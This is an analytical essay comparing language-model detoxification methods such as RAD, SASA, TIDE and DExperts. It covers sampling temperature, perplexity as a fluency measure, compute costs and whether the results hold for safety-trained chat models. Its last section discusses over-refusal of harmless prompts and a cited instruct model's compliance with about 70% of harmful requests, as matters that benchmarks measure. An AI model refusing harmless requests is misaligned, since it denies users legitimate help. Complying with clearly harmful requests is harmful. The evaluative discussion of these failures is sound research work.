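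Even an accurate judge may not be reliable enough to score strongly detoxified text. In the 2026 ToxiGen test by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged every toxic sentence and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one continuation in a hundred were toxic, just over half of the flagged continuations would be false alarms. Some of the test sentences may also have been in the model's training data, because ToxiGen was public before the model was released.

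Using a language model as the judge can recreate the overlap between training and evaluation. In self-reflective detoxification, a model learns from its own judgments of what is toxic. If the same model or a closely related one then graded the results, it would probably miss the same kinds of abuse that it failed to flag in training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by scoring their results with Perspective, but Perspective's closure means that later studies will have to choose another judge.

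## How sampling, prompts and fluency measures change the ranking

The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers sample the text, which prompts they choose and how they measure fluency, so even a perfect toxicity scorer wouldn't settle it. For example, Ko and colleagues found that SASA, which steers using the model's own representations, did far better than Toxification Reversal on GPT-2 Large with the challenging subset of prompts. When Saglam and Kalogerias reran both methods on the same model and prompts, Toxification Reversal did far better.

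### The same methods at two temperatures

Saglam and Kalogerias reran six earlier decoding-time methods as baselines for TIDE, their method of adjusting the prompt's embeddings. They scored all the output themselves, but left out self-debiasing and every fine-tuned model. In the main experiment they drew three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. For RAD, SASA and TIDE they also drew 25 continuations per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, to match the DExperts experiment.

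| Method, GPT-2 Large | Average maximum toxicity, temperature 0.1, 3 samples | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, temperature 1.0, 25 samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 4.13 | 0.912 | 7.66 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 6.63 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 | – | – |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 | – | – |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 | 4.18 | 0.501 | 11.53 |
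| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 4.20 | 0.448 | 13.57 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 | 0.519 | 10.79 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 | 0.366 | 12.22 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 | 0.324 | 13.98 |

At temperature 0.1, SASA had almost no effect. Even β = 500 only lowered toxicity to 0.557. Ko and colleagues had measured a drop from 0.883 to 0.267 with SASA at β = 500, and to 0.773 with Toxification Reversal.

A faulty installation is unlikely to be the reason, because SASA came close to its published results at temperature 1.0. With β = 100, it had a toxicity of 0.448 and a perplexity of 13.57, compared with the 0.433 and 13.64 that Ko and colleagues reported.

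### Where the software applies the temperature

RAD and SASA both add a bonus to each token's logit. The software can divide the logits by the temperature T before it adds the bonuses or afterwards. Suppose the base model prefers token A to token B by g logits, and the bonus for B is d logits larger than the bonus for A. The lead that A keeps is

g/T − d if the temperature comes before the bonus, and (g − d)/T if it comes after.

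At T = 1, adding the bonus before or after temperature scaling gives the same result. At T = 0.1, a bonus added after scaling has to exceed 10g to make B the more likely token, while a bonus added before scaling only has to exceed g.

Ko and colleagues print one decoding step that shows how much this matters. The base model gave "and" a probability of 58%, "which" 31% and "even" 4%, with two other words sharing the rest. SASA raised "even" to 99% and cut "which" to 1%. Its bonus for "even" must therefore have been larger than its bonus for "which" by about

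ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.04/0.31) ≈ 4.6 + 2.0 = 6.6 logits.

At a temperature of 0.1, the gap between the base model's logits for "which" and "even" would grow from 2.0 to 20.5. With the same bonus, "which" would then be about a million times more likely than "even".

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute SASA's failure to the distribution at low temperature, which is so sharply peaked that SASA's adjustments shift little probability away from toxic continuations. This explanation may be incomplete, because at β = 500 two candidates' bonuses can differ by up to 500 logits, which would easily overcome a lead of 20 logits.

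Nucleus sampling could explain the rest. SASA adjusts only the tokens in the nucleus, and in the example "and" would have a probability of 99.8% at temperature 0.1. A nucleus with p = 0.9 would contain no other word, so SASA could not change which token is chosen at any β. This fits the results for GPT-2 Large, where perplexity stayed between 4.17 and 4.20 from β = 10 to β = 500. It fits less well for Gemma 2-2B, where β = 500 lowered toxicity from 0.547 to 0.283 and more than tripled perplexity.

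The formulas in the RAD and SASA papers contain no temperature, so whether it is applied before or after the bonus depends on the code. Saglam and Kalogerias ran both methods with AISteer360, an IBM toolkit that Miehling (2026) presents as a common interface for steering methods. IBM's RAD code divides the logits by the temperature and then adds the bonus. It also passes the temperature to the ordinary generation routine, which may divide by it again. A second division would scale the logits and bonus equally, so it wouldn't undo the first division's effect on the bonus's relative weight. IBM's SASA demonstration uses a milder temperature of 0.6, with p = 0.9.

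Toxification Reversal and DeStein change the model's activations, so their effect is already in the logits when the software divides them by the temperature. If one of these methods lowers a swear word's logit by 1 relative to the alternatives, a temperature of 0.1 turns that into a difference of 10. This probably helps explain why both did well in the low-temperature test. SASA might do well there too if the code added its bonus before dividing by the temperature, so the result is little evidence of whether a model's representations are a good guide to toxicity.

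### Temperature and sample count changed together

The two experiments also differ in the number of continuations, which affects any measure based on the most toxic one. Drawing fewer continuations can only lower the expected maximum, but SASA's average maximum toxicity at β = 100 was higher with three continuations than with 25. The lower temperature must therefore have caused the increase and outweighed the effect of the smaller sample.

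The toxic rate leads to the same conclusion. SASA's rate at temperature 1.0 was 44.3% over 25 continuations. Over three it would have been at least

1 − (1 − 0.443)^(3/25) ≈ 7%,

the value if every prompt were equally risky, and at most 44.3%. The measured rate at temperature 0.1 was 62.1%, well above this range.

The same calculation can't separate the two effects for RAD or the unmodified model, because the sample size alone could explain both results. Over three continuations at temperature 1.0, RAD's rate at β = 100 would be between 3% and 23%, and its measured rate at temperature 0.1 was 4.6%. For the unmodified model, the range is 43% to 99%, and the measured rate was 64%.

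Saglam and Kalogerias varied the temperature while keeping three continuations at every setting above zero, but only for TIDE. Running RAD and SASA with three continuations at temperature 1.0 would have shown how much of the change came from temperature and how much from the number of continuations.

They defend the low temperature as typical of deployed chat systems, especially where safety matters, and argue that high-temperature tests mainly stress-test methods that change the sampling distribution. This argument is reasonable for a service that runs at 0.1, where three nearly identical replies fairly represent what users get. At 1.0, the evaluation also needs to cover rarer outputs, and 25 samples are more likely to include them.

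The low temperature also suits TIDE, which relies on the scores of individual completions. At temperature 1.0 these scores are noisy, so Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight completions for every comparison point. TIDE then had the lowest toxicity on GPT-2 Large, but also the highest perplexity. It is unclear whether TIDE had a better trade-off than RAD, because they didn't test RAD above β = 100 at that temperature.

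### Equal β is not equal strength

RAD's bonus is β times a reward between 0 and 1, so two candidates with rewards of 0.90 and 0.92 differ by only 1 logit at β = 50. SASA turns the candidates' margins into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies each share by β, so the average bonus with 20 candidates and β = 50 is 2.5 logits.

IBM's version of RAD differs from the one Deng and Raffel describe because it rescales the rewards at each step so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose three harmless candidates have rewards of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. In the original method with β = 50, the best candidate's probability relative to the worst rises by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7. In IBM's version it rises by a factor of e^50, so the best candidate is almost certain to be chosen. The rewards therefore override the base model's probabilities even when every candidate is harmless,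 which makes the text somewhat less fluent with almost no benefit.

This may be why RAD also behaved differently in the rerun. On the challenging subset with β = 100 and 25 samples, Ko and colleagues measured a toxicity of 0.596 and a perplexity of 7.55 for RAD. Saglam and Kalogerias got 0.366 and 12.22, while their SASA results nearly matched the earlier ones. Much stronger steering at the same β would lower toxicity and raise perplexity in this way. It would also explain how RAD overcame the peaked distribution at temperature 0.1, if RAD chose among a fixed number of top candidates. However, IBM's code is undated, so Saglam and Kalogerias may have used a version without the rescaling.

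Comparing methods at the same β can therefore be badly misleading, even within one table. On GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts, Ko and colleagues' results at β = 100 were 0.152 for SASA and 0.184 for RAD. SASA's lower toxicity came with a larger rise in perplexity, from 6.62 to 11.12, compared with 7.54 for RAD.

### RAD and SASA at similar perplexity

A fairer comparison picks the settings at which two methods have about the same perplexity. Ko and colleagues tested both methods at five strengths from β = 10 to β = 500, which gives the following pairs:

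| Base model and prompts | RAD: toxicity (perplexity) | SASA: toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic subset | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging subset | 0.383 (10.26) | 0.545 (11.47) |
| Llama-2-7b, non-toxic subset | 0.143 (6.41) | about 0.24 (6.41, interpolated) |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging subset, medium perplexity | 0.550 (6.86) | 0.624 (6.75) |
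| Llama-2-7b, challenging subset, highest perplexity | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |
| Llama-2-7b, AttaQ | 0.264 (10.5) | 0.142 (6.3) |

RAD had clearly lower toxicity than SASA on GPT-2 Large with both kinds of prompt, and on Llama-2 with harmless prompts. On Llama-2 with the challenging subset, which method had lower toxicity depends on the perplexity at which they are compared. By interpolation, their toxicity curves cross at a perplexity of about 7.03, where RAD's toxicity was 0.525 and SASA's 0.528. In their introduction, Ko and colleagues highlight the comparison at β = 500, just above that point, where SASA had lower toxicity.

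The leading method changes between perplexities of 6.86 and 7.33, a 7% difference that readers might not notice. In the DExperts experiment, human raters found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's, although its perplexity was 27% higher.

At the strongest setting, β = 500, SASA was also closer to its limit than RAD. As β grows, each method ends up always choosing its highest-scoring candidate in the nucleus, and further increases change nothing. Going from β = 300 to 500 on the challenging subset lowered SASA's toxicity only from 0.442 to 0.426, but lowered RAD's from 0.550 to 0.481. RAD's toxicity of 0.114 on GPT-2 Large is only the lowest in the range of β that Ko and colleagues tested, although they describe it as the lowest RAD can reach. With top-20 sampling, Deng and Raffel had reached 0.099 at β = 300, with a perplexity of 19.97.

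RAD's reward is bounded, which may explain SASA's lead on hard prompts. When a prompt is already abusive, every continuation may get a reward close to 0, leaving only small differences between candidates and weakening the steering. SASA's margin is an unbounded distance, so it can still separate bad candidates from worse ones. If this is right, IBM's rescaling should help RAD most on challenging prompts. RAD's low toxicity in the rerun fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

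SASA's clearest advantage is on AttaQ, where it has lower toxicity and lower perplexity, but this advantage also disappears at low temperature. On Llama 3.1-8B, Saglam and Kalogerias measured a toxicity of 0.169 and a perplexity of 5.17 for SASA at β = 500, compared with 0.113 and 3.92 for RAD at β = 100.

Sampling also affects how much toxicity a prompt set elicits. Saglam and Kalogerias regard AttaQ and BOLD as too easy to separate methods well, because the unmodified Llama 3.1-8B scored only 0.222 on AttaQ and 0.044 on BOLD. Ko and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and measured 0.468 on AttaQ and 0.214 on the first 1,000 BOLD prompts for the unmodified Llama-2-7b. The models are different, but the larger number of samples and the higher temperature probably account for part of the gap. AttaQ may therefore be a more useful toxicity test than the low-temperature results suggest.

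### Predictable text gets a good fluency score

Matching methods by perplexity only makes sense if perplexity measures fluency, but perplexity also depends on how random the sampling is. Suppose the reference model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the generator samples them in those proportions, the average perplexity is about 2.5. If it always picks the most likely one, perplexity falls to 1/0.6, or 1.7, even though the generator's underlying model hasn't changed. Lowering the temperature has the same effect. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the perplexity of unmodified GPT-2 Large from 7.66 to 4.13.

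The number of candidates matters for the same reason. Deng and Raffel ran RAD on GPT-2 Large with the 20 likeliest tokens and with the 50 likeliest:

| Setting | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| k = 50, β = 10 | 0.267 | 16.86 | 0.84 |
| k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| k = 50, β = 100 | 0.146 | 18.97 | 0.84 |
| k = 20, β = 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.79 |

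Raising the number of candidates (k) from 20 to 50 left toxicity almost unchanged and made the text more varied, but increased perplexity by more than a third. Perplexity was even higher with k = 50 and very weak steering than with k = 20 and β = 200, so judging by perplexity alone would make weak steering seem more damaging than strong steering. Deng and Raffel think a larger k hurts fluency by admitting more unlikely words. That may well be true of some continuations, but we can't tell from these figures whether the wording is clumsy or merely less predictable.

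Steering can appear to improve fluency. When Saglam and Kalogerias ran Qwen3-4B at temperature 1.0, RAD at β = 50 lowered perplexity from 7.59 to 6.47 and barely reduced toxicity. IBM's RAD code always restricts candidate tokens to a top-k set or a nucleus. If the unmodified model sampled from its whole vocabulary, the restriction alone could have lowered the perplexity.

Repetition is an extreme case of predictable text. Suppose a model writes ten tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 1/20 each, so the perplexity is 20. It then repeats the same ten tokens, and the reference model, having seen them once, gives each a probability of 0.8. The perplexity of the whole text is

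√(20 × 1.25) = 5.

The text now looks four times as predictable, although half of it is useless. Some of the steered outputs that Ko and colleagues print have a mild form of this problem. One SASA continuation reads "It's not even funny anymore. It's not even cute anymore", and one from RAD repeats its prompt from the beginning.

Niu and colleagues report distinct n-grams alongside perplexity to catch text that is "likely but generic, or diverse but unlikely". They dropped the measure in later experiments because it hardly varied between methods, but it does vary when steering is very strong. With RAD at β = 500, LLaMA 65B's Dist-2 fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Ko and colleagues, and Saglam and Kalogerias, report perplexity without any measure of variety, so readers can't tell from their results whether a method gained fluency by repeating itself.

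### The choice of reference model

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. Saglam and Kalogerias used a larger model from the same family as the generator, such as Llama 3.1-70B for Llama 3.1-8B. To justify this, they scored the unmodified models' continuations again with one shared reference model, Qwen3-14B:

| Generator | Perplexity, same-family reference | Perplexity, Qwen3-14B | Change |
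|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.36 | 5.31 | +58% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4.46 | +26% |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 | +23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 4.09 | −4% |

Gemma went from the lowest perplexity to the highest, and Qwen from the highest to the lowest. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that a shared reference model favours models from its own family, which have the same training data and tokenization. They also point out that the larger Llama model appears less fluent than the smaller Qwen model when Qwen3-14B is the reference. This is weaker evidence, because a larger model from one family doesn't necessarily write better than a smaller one from another.

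Perplexities from same-family reference models aren't comparable across families, because perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token and families divide text into different numbers of tokens. If two reference models both give a sentence a total log-probability of −40, its perplexity is e², or 7.4, under the model that splits it into 20 tokens and e^1.6, or 5.0, under the model that splits it into 25. A same-family reference is therefore suitable for comparing methods on one base model, but not for determining whether steered Llama text is more fluent than steered Gemma text.

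Niu and colleagues used two reference models in the same paper to measure the perplexity of their method, DetoxiGen. On Llama-2-7B, it was 26.55 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 22.31 with Llama-2-7B itself, though on a different sample of prompts. Any steering moves the text away from what the model would have written, so when the same model generates and scores the text, perplexity partly measures how far the text has moved, whether or not it reads badly.

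### Banning words on top of SASA

The clearest conflict between toxicity and perplexity appears when SASA is combined with a word filter. Ko and colleagues banned 403 words and reran SASA on Llama-2-7b with the challenging subset:

| β | Toxicity, SASA alone | Perplexity | Toxicity, SASA and filter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.829 | 5.72 | 0.517 | 14.15 |
| 100 | 0.528 | 7.03 | 0.247 | 18.84 |
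| 500 | 0.426 | 7.20 | 0.178 | 19.66 |

At β = 500 the filter also lowered the toxic rate from 44.7% to 8.0%. It worked far better than the word filter in the 2020 comparison, which had little effect on its own, probably because most of the toxic text SASA left was swearing, which a word list can catch. Ko and colleagues didn't try the filter with RAD, so the figure of 0.178 isn't evidence that SASA is the better method.

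The filter with β = 10 left more toxicity than SASA alone at β = 500 and had twice the perplexity, so it is not a substitute for steering.

An increase from 7.20 to 19.66 is very large. Over 20 tokens, it means that the total log-probability fell by

20 × ln(19.66/7.20) ≈ 20,

which is what would happen if three words in every continuation became about 800 times less likely. Ko and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the text may be less coherent, and some of it probably is. But many challenging prompts stop just before a swear word, and a reference model trained on web text expects the swear word. It will be surprised by a polite alternative as well as by nonsense, so some of the added perplexity may simply be the price of not swearing. Asking people to rate the filtered text would show how much.

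## What each approach costs to train and run

Methods that produce equally harmless and fluent text can still differ greatly in the resources they need. A fair comparison has to count one-off training, extra computation per token, memory and delay. Some methods also require control of the model.

### Access to the model

| What the operator must be able to do | Methods |
|---|---|
| Change the weights | DAPT, SGEAT, Quark, PPO, DPO |
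| Compute gradients through the model during generation | PPLM |
| Change internal activations | Toxification Reversal, DeStein |
| Read internal activations and change next-token probabilities | SASA |
| Read and change next-token probabilities | RAD, DExperts, GeDi, self-debiasing |
| Feed in edited embeddings instead of text | TIDE |
| Send prompts and read replies | Resampling |

Saglam and Kalogerias present TIDE as a method for black-box models because it needs neither gradients nor logits. But commercial services usually accept text, not embeddings, so TIDE needs a local copy of the model or an interface that accepts embeddings.

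Partial access can also make steering more expensive. Liu and colleagues had to choose each token themselves when they steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface. An outside user who does this normally has to send a new request for every token, and each request includes all the text so far. For a 12-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, the requests total 430 input tokens instead of 12.

### Counting operations

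Deng and Raffel estimate running costs by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. RAD's scorer, GPT-2 Small, has 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so it needs 0.17 billion operations to score one candidate and 3.4 billion to score 20. GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion operations per token and LLaMA 65B needs 128.85 billion. The cost of RAD relative to the unmodified model is therefore

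1 + 3.40/1.42 = 3.4 on GPT-2 Large, and 1 + 3.40/128.85 = 1.03 on LLaMA 65B.

The table compares these estimates with measured running times, given as multiples of the unmodified model's. Ko and colleagues timed RAD and SASA, and Liu and colleagues timed the other methods.

| Method | Estimate, GPT-2 Large | Estimate, LLaMA 65B | Measured time, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 1 | 1 | 1 |
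| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large experts | 3.0 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 | 270 |
| SASA | – | – | 1.4 |

The estimate for DExperts assumes that both experts are as large as GPT-2 Large. Small experts reduced toxicity just as well, and the same calculation gives 1.24 for DExperts with small experts. The estimate for RAD also depends on the settings, rising to 7.0 on GPT-2 Large with 50 candidates.

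The relative compute of 1.03 for LLaMA 65B assumes the GPT-2 scorer, which worked poorly on LLaMA. TinyLLaMA, which has a matching tokenizer, needs about 2.2 billion operations per candidate. Scoring 20 candidates with it would raise the relative compute to about 1.3 on a 65B model and 4.4 on a 7B model. RAD-Q, Troshin and colleagues' variant that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, would reduce the 7B figure to about 1.2.

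Methods that run the base model again add the same proportion of computation however large the model is. Self-debiasing needs at least one extra run per token, which takes about twice as much computation as plain generation, and Toxification Reversal needs two, which takes about three times as much. DeStein only adds stored vectors to the activations, which takes almost no computation.

### Measured times

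Ko and colleagues measured time and memory for two base models:

| | GPT-2 Large, hours | GPT-2 Large, memory | Llama-2-7b, hours | Llama-2-7b, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.1 | 3.1 GB | 2.9 | 15.5 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 | 4.3 GB | 5.6 | 16.7 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 | 3.8 GB | 3.1 | 17.3 GB |

Ko and colleagues found that RAD took 1.93 times as long as plain generation on Llama-2-7b, while Deng and Raffel's formula gives 1.26 times for a 7B model. They acknowledge that they didn't optimise the code or reuse earlier calculations, although RAD's one-directional scorer allows this reuse.

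*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes rebuilding the prompt at each step as typical of reward-guided decoding, and avoids it by caching past calculations. In *FastGuide* (2026), caching and skipping unnecessary recalculation cut the time per generation from 88.1 to 17.9 seconds with a large reward model. That experiment used a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text over repeated passes, so the saving may not carry over to RAD.

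Missing caches can't be the whole explanation, because RAD on GPT-2 Large took only 2.6 times as long as plain generation, while the formula predicts 3.4 times. The times for the unmodified models suggest another reason. Llama-2-7b needs about nine times as many operations per token as GPT-2 Large, but took only 1.4 times as long. When a GPU writes one token at a time, it often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so counting operations exaggerates the difference between a large model and a small one. RAD added 3.4 hours on GPT-2 Large and 2.7 on Llama. If plain generation with Llama had taken nine times as long as with GPT-2 Large, RAD's 2.7 hours would have added only 14%.

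SASA's 7% increase on Llama is surprisingly small given that SASA passes every candidate through the base model, which takes about 20 times as many operations with 20 candidates. The increase is probably small because the GPU can process the candidates together and the nucleus often contains only a few. I expect a larger increase on a busy server, which has less spare capacity because it is already processing many users' requests together.

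Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on a single GPU. Unmodified GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds per continuation, DExperts took 0.186 with small experts and 0.334 with large ones, and PPLM took 25.39. At this speed, PPLM would have needed 73 days for all 10,000 prompts in the non-toxic subset, compared with 6.5 hours for the unmodified model. PPLM's measured time is about 270 times the unmodified model's, far above Deng and Raffel's estimate. They assume one gradient update per token, whereas Liu and colleagues used ten, but adjusting for this would raise the estimate only to roughly 30 times.

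### Memory and delay

RAD added 1.2 GB of memory on both GPT-2 Large and Llama, and its memory use grows with the number of candidates. SASA added 0.7 GB on GPT-2 Large and 1.8 GB on Llama. It used more than RAD on Llama because its extra calculations go through the base model. DExperts with large experts keeps three models of the same size in memory, although two copies of GPT-2 Large would add little to the memory a 65B model needs.

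A second GPU could reduce the delay for methods like DExperts and GeDi, because their small models take the same input text as the base model and can run at the same time. RAD's scorer can only run after the base model has produced the candidates.

TIDE causes a longer delay because it writes and scores many trial completions before it replies. Saglam and Kalogerias report these times per prompt on the challenging subset:

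| Base model | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | RAD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.99 s | 3.25 s | 1.00 s |
| Gemma 2-2B | 4.54 s | 2.25 s | 1.17 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 s | 1.63 s | 0.61 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.93 s | 1.96 s | 1.16 s |

TIDE reportedly takes no more than 9 seconds, but that is the average for the slowest model, so some prompts must take longer. On Llama, TIDE needs about three rounds of 17 completions, or 54 in total. Easier prompts need only about one round. Processing each round as a batch reduces the delay but not the computation. RAD can show each token as soon as it is chosen, whereas a TIDE user sees nothing until the search ends.

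### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning pays for itself once the steering method's extra work per token adds up to more than the extra cost of training. If F is the cost of fine-tuning, S the cost of preparing the steering method and c its extra cost per token, the break-even number of tokens is

T = (F − S)/c.

DAPT provides a usable training cost. Liu and colleagues trained on 63.5 million tokens three times over, or 190 million in total. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because the backward calculation costs about twice as much as the forward one. For LLaMA 7B, which needs 12.89 billion operations per token, this gives

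F = 3 × 190 million × 12.89 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

RAD's scorer was trained on 2 million comments, with five passes through the data. Assuming about 65 tokens per comment, the average in Liu and colleagues' data from the same collection, S ≈ 0.3 × 10¹⁸. With c = 3.4 billion, the break-even point for LLaMA 7B is about 2.1 billion tokens.

The table assumes that larger models need the same amount of training text, and that a service writes 100,000 replies of 200 tokens a day:

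| Base model | Fine-tuning cost, operations | Break-even with RAD | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ | 140 million tokens | 1 week |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 billion tokens | 3.5 months |
| LLaMA 65B | 74 × 10¹⁸ | 22 billion tokens | 3 years |

Steering compares better with fine-tuning on larger models, because fine-tuning takes more compute as the model grows while the scorer stays the same size. But the break-even point depends heavily on the scorer and the code. At the 93% overhead that Ko and colleagues measured, rather than the estimated 26%, the 7B model breaks even after about 590 million tokens, or one month. With TinyLLaMA as the scorer and the same amount of training, it breaks even after only about 70 million tokens, or three and a half days.

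Self-debiasing with one description uses as much extra compute as DAPT's training after about 570 million tokens. TIDE reaches that point after about 11 million tokens with 54 completions per prompt, although a service with mostly harmless prompts would need fewer completions. These figures don't depend on the base model's size because both methods run that model again.

Measured times make fine-tuning look better still. Liu and colleagues don't report how long DAPT took, but they trained their large experts at about 6.3 million tokens an hour. At that speed DAPT would take 30 hours, compared with 16 for the two experts. DExperts then adds 0.24 seconds to each continuation, so the break-even point is

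(30.2 − 16.2) × 3,600 / 0.24 ≈ 210,000 continuations.

The break-even point is below the 250,000 continuations needed to test one method on the non-toxic subset. Small experts raise it to about 1.1 million, because they take 3 hours to train and add 0.092 seconds per continuation.

Counting operations instead gives 133 million tokens for the large experts, about 30 times the 4.2 million tokens in 210,000 continuations. The figures differ because a GPU can process many training tokens at once but must generate a continuation one token at a time. The figure for a server that handles many users at once would probably fall in between.

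All these figures use DAPT, which removes less toxicity than RAD or DExperts. Quark and PPO are more effective, but they also have to generate and score text during training, so it would take longer for the compute they save when running the model to match the compute used to train it.

Resampling may take less compute than either approach when toxic text is rare. If 3% of drafts are toxic, roughly the rate estimated earlier for GPT-2 Large on harmless prompts, replacing them adds about 3% to the compute used for generation. If RAD's scorer also checks each finished draft once, a 7B model would have to generate about 13 billion tokens before the added compute matched that of DAPT's training. However, the user would have to wait for the whole draft, and Wang and colleagues found that resampling let through more toxic text than one would expect.

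### Serving several models

Sharing a scorer saves less computation than its advocates suggest, because the scorer took little computation to train. For M models of the same size, the break-even total is (M × F − S)/c tokens. Ten 7B models sharing RAD's scorer would break even after 2.15 billion tokens each, compared with 2.07 billion for a single model. The number of tokens each model generates matters much more, so fine-tuning suits one heavily used model and steering suits a large collection of rarely used ones.

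Each new model also takes work to set up, even when the scorer stays the same. Lu and colleagues, who developed UniDetox, found that the same DExperts strength raised perplexity to 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but only to 25.92 on OPT-6.7B. An operator who copied the setting from one model to the other could badly damage the text. UniDetox avoids tuning settings for each model but still requires training each one.

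SASA also has to be prepared for each new model, although Ko and colleagues list it as needing neither retraining nor an external model. At 65 tokens per comment, running its 2 million labelled comments through the base model takes nearly a quarter as much computation as DAPT.

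## Whether the results carry over to safety-trained chat models

Most of the comparisons so far used models that only continue text, but most people now use chat models already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model might need no further detoxification, or steering might affect it differently. In one of the few direct tests, Ko and colleagues ran SASA, which steers by the model's own embeddings, and RAD, which uses an external scorer, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the challenging subset.

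The unsteered model was surprisingly toxic, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.727 and a toxic rate of 89.2%. This was not much better than Llama-2-7b, a plain completion model, which had 0.87 and 97.4%. SASA lowered these figures to 0.234 and 17.1% on the first model, far below the 0.426 and 44.7% it reached on Llama-2-7b.

SASA also beat RAD clearly. At a perplexity of about 7.39, average maximum toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD, whereas on Llama-2-7b the two methods had been nearly level at a perplexity of about 7. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model's embeddings more informative about toxicity, which would help SASA in particular. The same steering strengths on both models allow a rough check:

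| Average maximum toxicity | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.550 (37% lower) | 0.408 (44% lower) |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.528 (39% lower) | 0.283 (61% lower) |

SASA gained much more than RAD from the change of model, which fits the proposed explanation. But RAD also gained a little, and it doesn't use the embeddings. Safety training may have made harmless words more likely, giving both methods better candidates to choose from. Llama 3.1 is also a newer model with different training data, so measuring how much safety training contributed would require a test on its completion version.

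### Continuing text and answering a user

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Safety training mostly teaches the model what to write after the marker that starts the reply. Ko and colleagues describe their task as continuing a prompt by up to 20 tokens and don't mention a chat template or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They probably gave the model only the half-sentence, as they did with GPT-2 Large.

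The toxic rate of 89% supports the same conclusion. An assistant that receives half an abusive sentence as a message would often refuse or ask what the user wants. Without the chat template, nothing marks the text as a request, so the model continues it as it learned to from web text.

A raw continuation test is still useful for a developer who wants to use an instruction-trained model for autocomplete. It shows that the model can produce plenty of abusive text despite safety training, and that steering can suppress much of it. It doesn't show how often a chat user would see abuse, or whether SASA would help in a conversation. SASA learns its boundary between toxic and harmless text from standalone online comments, and nobody has shown that the boundary works equally well for replies in chat format.

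Models labelled "Instruct" haven't necessarily had much safety training either. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful questions. Results from one instruction-trained model may therefore not carry over to another.

### Polite answers can be dangerous

As the AttaQ results showed, a reply that explains how to commit a crime may still get a low toxicity score if it is polite. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) therefore measure how harmful a chat model's reply is instead of how rude it is.

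A model that answered every message with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would score close to zero for toxicity. It would also have excellent perplexity, because refusals are predictable. Most detoxification papers rely on these two measures, and this useless model would beat every method they test on both.

Averages are also less informative for chat models, which tend either to refuse or to comply. When Saglam and Kalogerias sent 2,000 adversarially worded harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B, the median harm score was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the highest was 0.951. The average can be low even when a few replies are very harmful, so the share of harmful replies is more useful.

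### Measuring harm, refusals and usefulness

Harmfulness labels record whether a reply could do damage, however it is worded. BeaverTails, a public collection of human judgments about model replies, has separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. Researchers can train a scorer on each set of labels and see whether a method made replies safer or merely less helpful. Other researchers use a general language model or a moderation service as the judge. OpenAI's moderation service scores a text in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and illicit activity.

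A moderation score doesn't show whether the model refused. Saglam and Kalogerias note that a refusal can score high if it repeats the harmful request, while a full but harmless answer scores low. Needless refusals have to be tested separately. *RISA* (2026) distinguishes under-refusal, which is replying to a harmful request without refusing it, from over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request on a sensitive subject.

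XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. A model might, for instance, object to a question about killing time at an airport. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, combine both kinds of mistake in one error rate:

(250/450) × share of harmless prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts answered.

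A model that refused everything would score 56%, and one that answered everything would score 44%. The evaluation also counts how many requests get a real answer in FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

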